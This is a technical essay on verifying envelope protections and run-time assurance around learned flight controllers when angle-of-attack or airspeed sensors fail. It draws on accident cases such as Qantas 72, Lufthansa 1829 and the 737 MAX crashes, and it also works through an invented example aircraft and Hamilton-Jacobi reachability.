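# Verifying envelope protection around learned controllers when sensors fail or degrade

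## What an envelope protection does and why its sensors matter

Every aircraft has an envelope, which is the set of speeds, altitudes, loads and angles within which it can fly safely. If the aircraft flies too slowly, the wing can't carry its weight, and if it flies too fast, the structure may fail. The angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, also has a limit. Beyond that limit, the airflow breaks away from the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls. An envelope protection is a function in the flight control computers that limits or overrides commands that would take the aircraft out of its envelope. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with a full set of these protections. When its pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back, the nose rises only until the wing reaches the highest allowable angle of attack. On the Boeing 777, by contrast, pilots can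 override the limits by using enough force.

Aircraft need envelope protection because their ordinary controls can take them outside their safe flight envelope. In *Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions*, Foster, Cunningham and colleagues tested scale models of a large transport airplane in NASA's wind tunnels and found that it stalled at an angle of attack near 12 degrees. Full nose-up elevator could hold the airplane at a steady 25 degrees.

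Designers wrote these protections for human pilots, but the same kind of function can also surround a learned controller. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation rather than from hand-written rules.

### The parts of the loop

An aircraft's state at any moment is the small set of numbers, such as angle of attack, pitch rate and airspeed, that together with the commands determines its next motion. Onboard computers have no direct access to the state, so they rely on sensors that measure parts of it. A small vane on the fuselage turns with the airflow to measure angle of attack, a Pitot tube facing the flow measures a pressure from which a computer calculates airspeed, and gyroscopes measure rotation. Software combines these readings into a state estimate. The difference between the estimate and the true state is the estimation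 error.

The learned controller uses the estimate to produce a command. The envelope protection uses both the estimate and the command to decide whether to let the command through or change it. Actuators then move the control surfaces, the aircraft responds, and the sensors measure the result. This cycle repeats many times a second and forms a closed loop, so an error in one part spreads to all the others.

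The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines the protection as a mathematical function that takes a state x and a desired command u_des and returns an actual command u_act. The function should keep the state within the limits and, as far as that allows, keep u_act close to u_des. Run-time assurance is the general term for architectures that bound an unverified function in this way while it runs, typically with a monitor, a switch and a simpler backup controller.

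### Learned controllers and the case for surrounding them

Much of the interest in learned controllers comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its commands by trial and reward. It can handle many state variables at once and tasks for which nobody knows how to write good rules. Some versions keep learning in flight. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* describes one that adapted to the configuration of a CS-25 class airplane (the European category for large aeroplanes). The paper identifies validation by flight test as a key obstacle to adopting such methods.

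Flights controlled by trained networks are no longer rare. In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit. Run-time assurance was on board in "shadow mode", so the engineers could see how it would have responded, but it could not intervene. The same month the US defence research agency (DARPA, 2026) described flights of modified F-16 fighters controlled by an AI agent, with a pilot in the cockpit who can take back control by flipping a switch.

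A pilot who can disengage the controller is a good safeguard for an experiment, but routine operation requires verification, which means showing that the system meets its requirements. This is hard for neural networks because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, their complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees. A protection around the controller avoids much of this difficulty because its proof does not depend on how the controller computes u_des. The proof therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and it remains valid after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that run-time assurance should add to the confidence engineers already have in a controller, not substitute for it.

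Their main example of a working system is Auto GCAS, which keeps F-16s from hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The protection did not depend on the failed controller being human.

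### Correct action and adequate data

Judging an envelope protection means checking both that it acts correctly on correct data and that the data it receives are good enough to act on. Most of the mathematics in the field addresses correct action, and a proof of that alone does not establish safety.

Suppose an engineer has proved that for every recoverable state x (one from which the backup controller can still keep the aircraft inside its envelope) and every command u_des, the protection's response F(x, u_des) leaves the aircraft in a recoverable state. In flight, the computer instead evaluates F(x̂, u_des), where x̂ = x + e is the estimated state and e is the estimation error. The proof does not include e, so it is equally valid for an aircraft with perfect sensors and one whose angle-of-attack vane froze ten minutes ago. In the second aircraft, the protection logic works correctly but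 computes its response for an angle of attack the wing no longer has.

Envelope protection with a failed sensor can be worse than no protection. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed inertial navigation system (the unit that derives attitude and position from gyroscopes and accelerometers) could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, an outcome the design must exclude. In airliners, a protective function acting on bad angle-of-attack data has already been a cause of fatal crashes. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore forbid a recovery while any subsystem that supports it has failed. This rule is sensible with a pilot on board, but a learned controller would then fly on without protection, perhaps using the same faulty readings. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey, makes the related point that a filter can fail together with the planner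 it guards if both use the same corrupted camera stream (a common-cause failure). Sensor errors thus enter the loop through both the controller and the protection. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares repairs at these two places, either correcting the actions of a learned policy that keeps small drones apart when satellite navigation degrades or correcting the observations the policy receives.

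*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) reports that every statement of the safety guarantee known to its author assumes either that the monitor works from the true state or that the error in its estimate is bounded and random. The paper concerns mobile phone networks in which an attacker may control some of the measurements, but its central argument is general. If two trajectories produce identical measurements but only one stays within the safe set, any monitor that works from those measurements must respond to both in the same way, however good its model or fast its computer. It will therefore either interrupt a safe flight or miss an unsafe one. This limits what any aircraft protection can achieve, but it does not predict how often one will fail, because a broken vane will seldom produce the readings that an attacker would choose.

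Some researchers have begun to account for sensor error in their safety proofs. Rober, Rose and How (2026) observe in *GUARDIAN* that most work on safety filters (protections that change an unsafe command as little as necessary) assumes perfect state information. They replace the single state estimate with a box of possible states that must contain the true one, and let a command through unchanged only if it is safe from every state in the box. The guarantee then holds despite wrong readings, as long as the errors stay within the bounds that determine the size of the box.

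Someone still has to justify the bounds on sensor error. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, lists fresh state estimates "with justified uncertainty bounds" among the things a safety filter needs besides correct optimisation. Engineers often express this dependence as an assume-guarantee contract, in which one component guarantees something about its output if an assumption about its input holds, and another component has to guarantee that assumption. An envelope protection's contract might guarantee that the aircraft stays inside its envelope if the error in the angle of attack stays below a given number of degrees. The sensors and whatever checks them have to keep the error below that limit, because further work on the protection's logic cannot ensure it.

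### Why the edge of the envelope is the hard place

In the middle of the envelope, a wrong reading usually does little harm because there is room to correct its effects. Near the limit, there is less room and less time. A protection also has to act late, because operators resent unnecessary interventions. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots dived at the ground and began to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would count as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Any sensor delay reduces that margin.

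Sensors can become less accurate near the edge of the flight envelope. Larson (1984), in *Evaluation of a Flow Direction Probe and a Pitot-Static Probe*, compared probes on an F-14 fighter with calibrated reference instruments at angles of attack up to 63 degrees. The nose probe, which derives flow direction from the pressure at five small holes, was typically wrong by more than 2 degrees at high angles. In one manoeuvre, the angle of attack rose to 43 degrees and then fell at about 15 degrees per second. At some angles above 20 degrees, the probe's readings during the fall differed from those during the rise by at least 6 degrees. Larson traced such errors to imprecise pressure measurements and the lag of air in the tubing. The reference pressures were also uncertain, by about 1 percent at low flow angles and, in Larson's judgement, well over 10 percent at higher ones. These figures do not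 carry over to modern airliners, because the instruments are old and airliners do not fly at 43 degrees, but it is still a mistake to judge a sensor by its behaviour in gentle flight.

Training data are also scarce beyond the normal flight envelope. Foster and colleagues found that the aerodynamic databases behind airliner simulators are typically not designed to be accurate there, because simulator certification requires little accuracy in that region and manufacturers do not normally take the measurements. Simulators fill the gap by extrapolating. One simulator used for pilot training extrapolated the pitching moment between 20 and 30 degrees angle of attack and held it constant above 30. Compared with wind-tunnel data, it overstated the airplane's stability between 20 and 30 degrees and the elevator's effectiveness above 20. A network trained on such a simulator would learn to rely on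 more control power than the real aircraft has.

These difficulties occur together, at the point where the protection has to take over. Someone judging the protection therefore needs to know the sensor's error close to the limit during a fast manoeuvre. The sensor's average accuracy over thousands of ordinary flight hours is of little use for this.

### Proof, statistical evidence and test

A proof covers all cases that satisfy its assumptions, and no others. A test runs the real machine or a simulation under known conditions. It can reveal a fault that nobody thought to include in the model, but it doesn't establish how the system behaves under untested conditions. Statistical evidence comes from many runs or hours of service. It can support the claim, with a certain confidence, that failures occur below a certain rate, provided that future operation resembles the sample.

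In *GUARDIAN*, Rober and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts in the safe set stays there at every step if two assumptions hold. Engineers can check one of them in advance. The other, roughly that the box of possible states stays small enough, needs checking during operation. To validate the theorem, they simulated 100,000 sample trajectories of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, with deliberate disturbances in the camera images from which a network estimated its position. Such samples can reveal a mistake in the code or an assumption that fails, but they cannot make the theorem more general.

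Sampling alone is not enough to establish the low failure rates that aviation requires. If 100,000 independent runs all passed, they would support a failure rate below about 3 in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence. In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one failure in a billion flight hours.

Many protections predict the aircraft's path under the backup controller and check that each computed point lies within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this does not strictly prove the path safe, because the aircraft could leave the limits between two points. They consider the check sufficient for most practical purposes and describe ways to close the gap.

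The two questions about a protection need different mixtures of evidence. Proof can settle much of whether the protection acts correctly, because that depends on software and a mathematical model. Whether a vane gives a usable reading depends on metal, ice and wiring, so any proof about it has to start from an assumption that only tests and service records can support.

### An invented aircraft for the arithmetic

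The effect of sensor errors is easiest to follow on numbers. The aircraft below is invented, and far simpler than any real one.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Limit on angle of attack, α | 15 degrees |
| Pitch acceleration, u | anything from −20 to +20 degrees per second squared |
| Damping | ignored |
| Learned controller | may command any u in that range at any moment |

The commanded acceleration changes the rate at which α changes, and only that rate changes α. The state is therefore the angle and its rate, and the protection needs an estimate of both. Control engineers call such a system a double integrator. Hobbs and colleagues also use one, to model a car driving straight at a wall. Here the 15-degree limit corresponds to the wall and full nose-down command to full braking.

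The protection has to allow for the learned controller commanding full nose-up just short of the limit. The simplified model is cautious in leaving out damping, which resists rotation in a real aircraft and would help stop the nose. But it is optimistic in assuming a full 20 degrees per second squared of pitch acceleration at every angle of attack, because the elevator lost effectiveness as the angle increased in wind-tunnel tests by Foster and colleagues.

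## What went wrong when aircraft protections acted on bad sensor data

Airliners have flown with computerised envelope protections since the late 1980s, and accident investigators have documented in detail what happens when those protections receive wrong data. None of the systems in this section was a learned controller; engineers wrote their rules by hand, and they limited commands from pilots and autopilots. The cases still matter for learned controllers because the problems lay in the protection and its data, and a protection around a neural network can have the same problems. In several of these flights, a pilot noticed that the aircraft's behaviour made no sense and worked against the protection or switched part of it off. With a learned controller, nobody will do this unless the designers provide for it.

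### How the protection works and how it hands back authority

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The rule that turns stick movements into surface movements is called a control law. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian accident investigators' report on an Airbus A330, describes the three main levels of control law in Airbus aircraft.

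Normal law provides full envelope protection, with limits on angle of attack, load factor, pitch, roll and high speed. After certain failures, the computers can no longer provide all of these protections reliably enough, so they switch to alternate law. Some protections disappear, including the one for high angle of attack, and others work by different rules. Further failures lead to direct law, which has no envelope protection and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the stick.

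The angle-of-attack protection in normal law uses two thresholds. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by the German accident investigators, describes them for the A321, a longer version of the A320. Above the lower threshold, AlphaProt, the stick position commands an angle of attack. Pulling the stick fully back commands the upper threshold, AlphaMax, and releasing it returns the aircraft to AlphaProt. The computers also stop further nose-up trim. If the autopilot is flying, it disconnects one degree above AlphaProt and the protection takes over. Both thresholds fall as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises.

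The aircraft has three angle-of-attack vanes, and each sends its reading to its own air data unit, which also works out airspeed and altitude.

The two lower laws are designed for an aircraft with a pilot. When the computers find their data unreliable, they pass authority to a person who can compare instruments and look out of the window. A learned controller in the pilot's place would keep flying without protection, as it would under the Auto GCAS rule that forbids a recovery after a subsystem has failed.

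### Two frozen vanes with opposite effects

On 27 November 2008, an A320 of XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in southern France to check its systems before it went back to its owner, Air New Zealand. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) describe the investigation they carried out with colleagues at BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered the casings of two of them. According to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, the vanes of both sensors stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and stayed in place for the rest of the flight. David and Sartorius call the two positions identical, but Albright, in a case study that quotes the full BEA report, gives 4.2 and 3.8 degrees.

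Later, at about 4,000 feet, the crew improvised a check of the angle-of-attack protection. They reduced thrust, let the speed fall and waited for the computers to lower the nose. The frozen readings stayed around 4 degrees as the real angle rose, so the protection never triggered. The cockpit display also showed wrong values for the speeds at which the protection should have triggered.

A stall warning sounded close to the true stall angle, which meant that the third vane was working. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose. Shortly afterwards, the flight controls changed from normal to direct law. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser (the adjustable tailplane) to full nose-up, and in direct law nothing moved it back automatically. The captain did not use the manual trim wheel or keep the thrust down, and the nose rose past 50 degrees. The aircraft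 climbed about 1,000 feet and then fell into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

The BEA made four recommendations, which covered non-revenue flights, the qualification of equipment, the consequences of changes in control law, and recovery from an approaching stall. None was about how the computers compare the three vanes.

Almost six years later, on 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack vanes froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the BFU's account, which includes Airbus's analysis of the flight data, the vanes stuck at about 19,500 feet, in air at −35 °C, and kept giving a reading of about 4.5 degrees. As the aircraft climbed and its Mach number rose, the protection's limit, AlphaProt, fell toward that reading. The co-pilot saw the limit moving on his display and disconnected the autopilot. AlphaProt was then 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees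 below the frozen reading, so the protection pushed the nose down.

The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet. From then on, the pilots had to hold the stick more than halfway back to fly level.

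To find the fault, the crew then reset two computers, which had no effect. On advice from the airline's technicians, they switched off air data unit 3, which received data from the only working vane, but this didn't help either. The technicians then looked at the three readings the aircraft had sent and suspected that vanes 1 and 2 had frozen. About 55 minutes after the autopilot came off, the crew switched off unit 2. This put the flight controls into alternate law, which removed the angle-of-attack protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

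BFU's description of the comparison logic explains why the computers rejected the air data unit with the good vane. The computers compare each of the three values with their mean and reject a unit whose value deviates by more than a threshold. As long as they have not rejected unit 1 or 2, they calculate with those two alone. If both frozen vanes read *a* and the good one reads *b*, the mean is (2*a* + *b*)/3. Each frozen reading then differs from the mean by |*b* − *a*|/3 and the good reading by twice that, so the good reading always crosses the threshold first. On the Lufthansa flight, this happened about a minute after the protection had activated.

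The frozen readings were almost the same on both flights. The XL Airways aircraft was flying slowly with its flaps and landing gear out, so the limit stayed well above 4 degrees and the protection failed to act when the crew needed it. In the Lufthansa aircraft, the limit dropped below the frozen reading and the protection acted unnecessarily. A frozen sensor can cause either error, depending on whether the limit drops below the frozen reading.

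The vanes' manufacturer examined all three from the Lufthansa aircraft, and the investigators present saw no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. In December 2014, Airbus told A320-family crews to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened again, and warned that even full back stick might not stop the nose from dropping. The European regulator EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day. Airbus called it provisional while it worked on a final solution. Airbus and EASA took similar action for the A330 and A340.

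### A filter that let the second spike through

On 7 October 2008, seven weeks before the XL Airways accident, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the A330's three air data units began to label values of one quantity as another. All three angle-of-attack vanes were working, but the unit sent the flight control computers short spikes of 50.6 degrees as valid data when the true angle was about 2 degrees.

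Airbus had designed a filter against single wrong values. For most quantities, the A330's computers took the median of the three readings. Angle of attack was an exception, because vanes 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage and can both be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways. The computers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, with extra steps to keep a bad reading out of it. ATSB reconstructed how two spikes got through:

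1. The first spike differed from the median, so the computers stopped using current readings and held the last good value, 2.3 degrees, for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended in less than a second. A longer one would have made the computers reject the unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers took the current average for one sample without comparing the readings or limiting the size of the jump. A second spike was present at that moment, and the average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26 degrees.
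4. The angle-of-attack protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. A second function, which counters a tendency of the nose to rise at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6 more.
5. The spike ended after about 0.4 seconds, but the filter's limit on rapid changes was working again and let the value fall back only gradually. The nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds in all, and during that time the captain's stick had no effect on pitch.

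Averaging defeated another safeguard. The computers would have dropped to alternate law, and lost the angle-of-attack protection, if the value they used had left the range from −10 to +30 degrees. The faulty reading of 50.6 degrees was outside this range, but its average with a correct reading was within it.

Vertical acceleration reached −0.8 g, which threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. Nine of the 12 crew and at least 110 of the 303 passengers suffered injuries. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

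The ATSB counted three cases of such spikes in the 128 million hours that this type of air data unit had operated. In 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, the spikes moved the elevators in only one case. This record met the certification requirements. In the early 1990s, peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed the flaw. The ATSB thought testers would not realistically have tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless someone had already suspected a problem.

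Within about a week, Airbus issued a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. When the same failure occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then rewrote the filter to remove the 1.2-second hold and reject a source whose readings oscillate. Airbus also reviewed how its computers handled other data from these units, including on the A320 and A380.

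### One sensor feeding a powerful command

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the stabiliser to lower the nose when the measured angle of attack was high and the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. Its effect was similar to that of envelope protection, although the aircraft has conventional controls and MCAS was not a full envelope protection. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes, but the original MCAS used only one on each flight.

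On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the vane MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high because it had been miscalibrated. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and after a few seconds MCAS pushed it down again. This continued until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 lost one vane's data during take-off and crashed after a similar struggle, killing 157. Tests by the sensor's manufacturer indicated that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane, but the Ethiopian investigators attributed the failure to an electrical fault.

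The Ethiopian aircraft's systems did detect a problem with its data. Five seconds after the stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall, both pilots' displays showed a message that the left and right airspeeds disagreed. A similar message about altitude followed two seconds later. These messages relied on comparing data from the two sides, which MCAS did not do.

Investigators have disagreed about how much the crew could have done. According to FlightGlobal, BEA argued that the stick shaker should have led the pilots to carry out the stall-recovery steps from memory, but they did only one and left the automatic thrust control engaged. Even if BEA is right, the design relied on people to diagnose a false stall warning just after take-off and then stop a separate system from moving the stabiliser, and a protection around a learned controller could not rely on people to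 do this.

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide in March 2019, and US authorities cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both vanes and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because two vanes are enough to detect a disagreement but not to decide which one is right. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and the pilots can always overcome its command with the control column.

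### A correct shutdown at the worst moment

Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of BEA's final report, ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes and the measured airspeeds became unreliable. As designed, the flight control system rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust control, and changed to a control law with fewer protections.

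The pilots recognised that they had lost reliable airspeed but did not carry out the checklist for it. Without the angle-of-attack protection, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did nothing to recover. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew may have thought the stall warnings were false, or may have taken the shaking of the airframe for a sign of excessive speed.

The decision to reject the airspeeds is hard to fault, because a protection that used them could have forced a dangerous manoeuvre. The problem was that the aircraft lost its autopilot, thrust control and stall protection within moments of each other, at night and at an altitude where the safe range of speeds is narrow. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but normal law did not return.

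The way the A330 groups its data can make this loss unnecessarily large. The ATSB explains that if one value from an air data unit deviates for too long, the computers reject all the air data from that unit, so a bad airspeed can also remove a good angle of attack. A second rule added to the confusion on Air France 447. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning came back.

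BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects that included pilot training and equipment certification.

### Corrupted data inside a flight control computer

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a crew command and lost altitude. The pilots diverted to Tampa, and several passengers went to hospital. This case involved corrupted computer data rather than a failed sensor. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The weakness was in certain elevator-aileron computers, which calculate elevator and aileron movements on the A320 family. EASA ordered airlines to modify or replace the affected computers before the next flight. The action covered about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only a return to earlier software, while others needed new hardware.

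The ATSB had drawn attention to this type of hazard in 2011. A high-energy particle can strike a chip and change its data, which engineers call a single event effect. The ATSB examined this as a possible trigger for the Qantas data spikes but could not confirm it or rule it out. Such explanations are hard to confirm because a unit may work normally after a restart, as the one from Qantas 72 did.

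Even if three vanes work and their readings are compared perfectly, the comparison does not protect against a value that changes afterwards. Each flight control computer on the A330 has two channels, with separate processors and memories, that do the same calculation and compare the results. Someone reviewing a protection should find the last point where the data are checked and identify what could still change them before they reach the actuator.

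### The failure patterns and what to check

The sensor and air data cases fall into five patterns. Some flights appear twice because the fault in the data and the wrong action that followed need separate checks.

| Failure pattern | Flights | Check for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | XL Airways 888T, Lufthansa 1829 | Give two of the three sensors the same wrong value and see whether anything still uses the third |
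| Transient passing a filter | Qantas 72 | Vary the timing of short faults around every hold, delay and reset in the input software |
| Single source | Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302 | Trace each command back to its sensors and look for any that one bad reading can trigger |
| Correct shutdown at the worst moment | Air France 447 | For each shutdown, find out what flies the aircraft next and which data it still has |
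| False activation | Lufthansa 1829, Qantas 72, Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302 | Feed in a false high reading during safe flight and measure how far the protection moves the aircraft |

The test for a wrong majority should cover a whole flight, since the limit may change while the reading stays fixed. On the invented aircraft with its 15-degree limit, two vanes frozen at 4 degrees would always show 11 degrees of margin, even in a stall. A reviewer should also question any claim that two sensors will not fail together. Airbus had judged the simultaneous failure of two air data sources on the A330 and A340 "extremely improbable". Multiplying the failure rates of two vanes ignores shared causes, such as one person wetting both with a hose.

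Testing for transients needs fewer runs than one might expect, because the software's time constants indicate where to look. The A330's computers checked the angle of attack every 0.04 seconds. Trying a second spike at each of these steps over three seconds takes 75 runs, or 1,875 with 25 different spike lengths. A simulator could easily do that many. This is easier to say in hindsight, and the ATSB is right that nobody can test every pattern of inputs. A sweep with two spikes, for example, would not find a flaw that takes three to trigger.

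A reviewer has to check which input each command depends on and how much the command can do if that input is wrong. Counting sensors is not enough to rule out dependence on a single source. The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS acted on one without comparing it with the other.

The controller that takes over after a shutdown should not need the data that caused the shutdown. The Lufthansa crew checked their airspeed by comparing pitch and engine power with values in a handbook. An automatic backup could fly for a while on similar values. If only the learned controller remains, the reviewer needs evidence of how it behaves without those inputs.

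Because protection can activate falsely, designers need to limit how strongly and how long it can act on a wrong reading, though these limits also weaken it in a real emergency. The A330's angle-of-attack protection was limited more tightly near the ground, where a false activation is more dangerous. Below 500 feet, it acted only after the reading had stayed too high for two seconds. The computers rejected any source that deviated for more than one second, so spikes from a single unit could not trigger the protection at that height. Airbus simulated the Qantas fault at approach speed just above 500 feet, where the delay no longer applied, and found that the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

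## Defining the envelope and the states from which it can still be kept

Envelope protection that waits until the angle of attack reaches its limit usually acts too late, because the nose is still rising and needs time to stop. The designer therefore has to define both the limit and a boundary inside it where the backup controller has to take over.

### Choosing the limit

Engineers establish flight envelopes mainly through flight testing, as Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues note in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026). The angle-of-attack limit has to prevent both a stall and excessive structural load. Lift grows with the angle of attack and with the square of the airspeed, so a fast aircraft can overload its wings well below the stall angle. The design in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*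 (2025) therefore uses the lower of the stall angle and the angle that produces the maximum permitted load. This protection needs correct airspeed as well as angle-of-attack readings, because an airspeed reading that is too low raises the load-based limit.

Some limits are less absolute than others. Mballo and colleagues divide an aircraft's states into nominal, degraded and critical ones. In an emergency landing, a pilot may have to load the airframe beyond its nominal range for a few seconds, and a rule against this could make a safe landing impossible. Their method adds up a penalty for every moment in the degraded region, requires the total to stay within a set maximum, and forbids the critical region entirely. The distinction is useful when writing requirements, because a protection that treats every limit as critical will intervene more often than it needs to. On the invented aircraft,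 the 15-degree limit is critical.

### The recoverable set

An aircraft can be inside its limits but no longer able to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The recoverable set excludes such states because the backup controller could not keep the machine inside its envelope from there.

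This set depends on the backup controller as well as on the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest set of states from which some permitted control could keep the aircraft safe. A gentle backup controller can do so from only part of that set. For example, if the backup on the invented aircraft used only half of the available nose-down acceleration, it would need twice the angle to stop a given rotation.

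### The calculation with perfect sensors

Let q be the rate at which the angle of attack is rising, in degrees per second. The backup commands full nose-down until the rise stops, then holds the angle or reduces it. Before it stops, the angle rises by a further q²/(2a), the same formula as a car's braking distance, where a is the available deceleration of 20 degrees per second squared. At 10 degrees per second this is 100/40 = 2.5 degrees, so the backup has to act by the time the angle reaches 12.5 degrees.

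This assumes that the backup takes over immediately. If the learned controller commands full nose-up for a further time τ before the switch, the angle goes on rising and so does its rate. With a_up for the greatest nose-up acceleration and a_down for the greatest nose-down acceleration, the angle needed is:

Δα = qτ + ½ a_up τ² + (q + a_up τ)² / (2 a_down)

The first two terms give the rise during the delay, and the last gives the rise while the backup stops the rotation. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, the sum is 1.0 + 0.1 + 3.6 = 4.7 degrees, so the decision to switch must be made by 10.3 degrees.

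| Rate of rise (degrees per second) | Latest angle, immediate switch | Latest angle, 0.1-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 15 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

Without the rate q, a protection would have to intervene at 0.8 degrees to cover every case in the table, which would make normal flight impossible. An error in q matters more when the aircraft is rotating fast, because the stopping angle grows with the square of q.

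A delay of a tenth of a second is not pessimistic. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) simulate a missile whose fins have a range of 60 degrees and move at up to 90 degrees per second. Even at top speed, the fins would need two-thirds of a second to cross that range.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

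The invented aircraft is simple enough that a formula gives the boundary of its recoverable set. For most aircraft models no such formula exists, and a computer has to find the boundary numerically. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the most general way to do this.

The margin function ℓ(x) is positive inside the limits and negative outside. For the invented aircraft, ℓ is 15 − α. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin along the path from state x under the best possible commands. If V(x) is zero or more, some choice of commands keeps the whole path within the limits, as *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains. If V(x) is negative, every choice leads to a violation.

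*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), models control under wind and other disturbances as a game between two players. One chooses commands to keep the aircraft out of the unsafe region, and the other chooses disturbances to push it in. The opponent sees each command before responding, because the guarantee has to hold even for the gust that is worst for that command. Real wind does not react to the elevator, but that gust could still occur by chance.

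A solver computes V on a grid of states, working backward in time:

1. At every grid point, V starts as the margin ℓ(x).
2. For each point, the solver calculates how fast V would change under the best command against the worst disturbance. This is H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d), where f is the aircraft's equation of motion and ∇V describes how V varies from one state to the next.
3. Where even the best command loses margin, the solver lowers V. Elsewhere it leaves V unchanged, so V keeps the smallest margin found so far.
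4. It repeats these steps until it has covered the chosen time horizon.

The command that achieves the maximum in step 2 is also an optimal backup command, so the method produces a controller along with the set.

For the invented aircraft without disturbances, V = 15 − α − q²/40 when the angle is rising, which is the braking formula again. The rate of change of V is −q(1 + u/20), which is zero at full nose-down command and negative at every other command. So while the angle is rising, the aircraft can keep its remaining margin but can't regain any.

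*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) points out that the guarantee from any such calculation holds only for its time horizon, so the horizon needs checking. Suppose an engineer used a horizon of 0.2 seconds on the invented aircraft. From 13 degrees and 10 degrees per second, the angle would reach 14.6 degrees in that time under full nose-down command, and the solver would label the state safe, even though the angle would later peak at 15.5 degrees, outside the envelope. Engineers usually avoid this by extending the horizon until the set stops changing.

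The main drawback is that each added state greatly increases the computation required. Nabi, Lombaerts and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Structural Failure on the Safe Flight Envelope of Aircraft*, give the computation as proportional to Nⁿ⁺¹, for n states and N grid points along each. With 100 points per state, each added state multiplies the computation by 100. Their full equations of motion have nine states, which would need 10¹⁸ grid points at that resolution. In 2018 they knew of no flight envelope calculation by this method with more than four states.

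Faster hardware and software have since shortened the time needed to solve four-state problems. The solver in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) handles a standard three-state pursuit problem 112 times a second on one workstation graphics card. It takes 16 milliseconds to solve a four-state problem with 31 points along each axis, about a million in all. That is fast enough to recompute the set during flight. But 31 points spread over 30 degrees of angle of attack would be one degree apart, which is coarse when the stopping angle is only 2.5 degrees.

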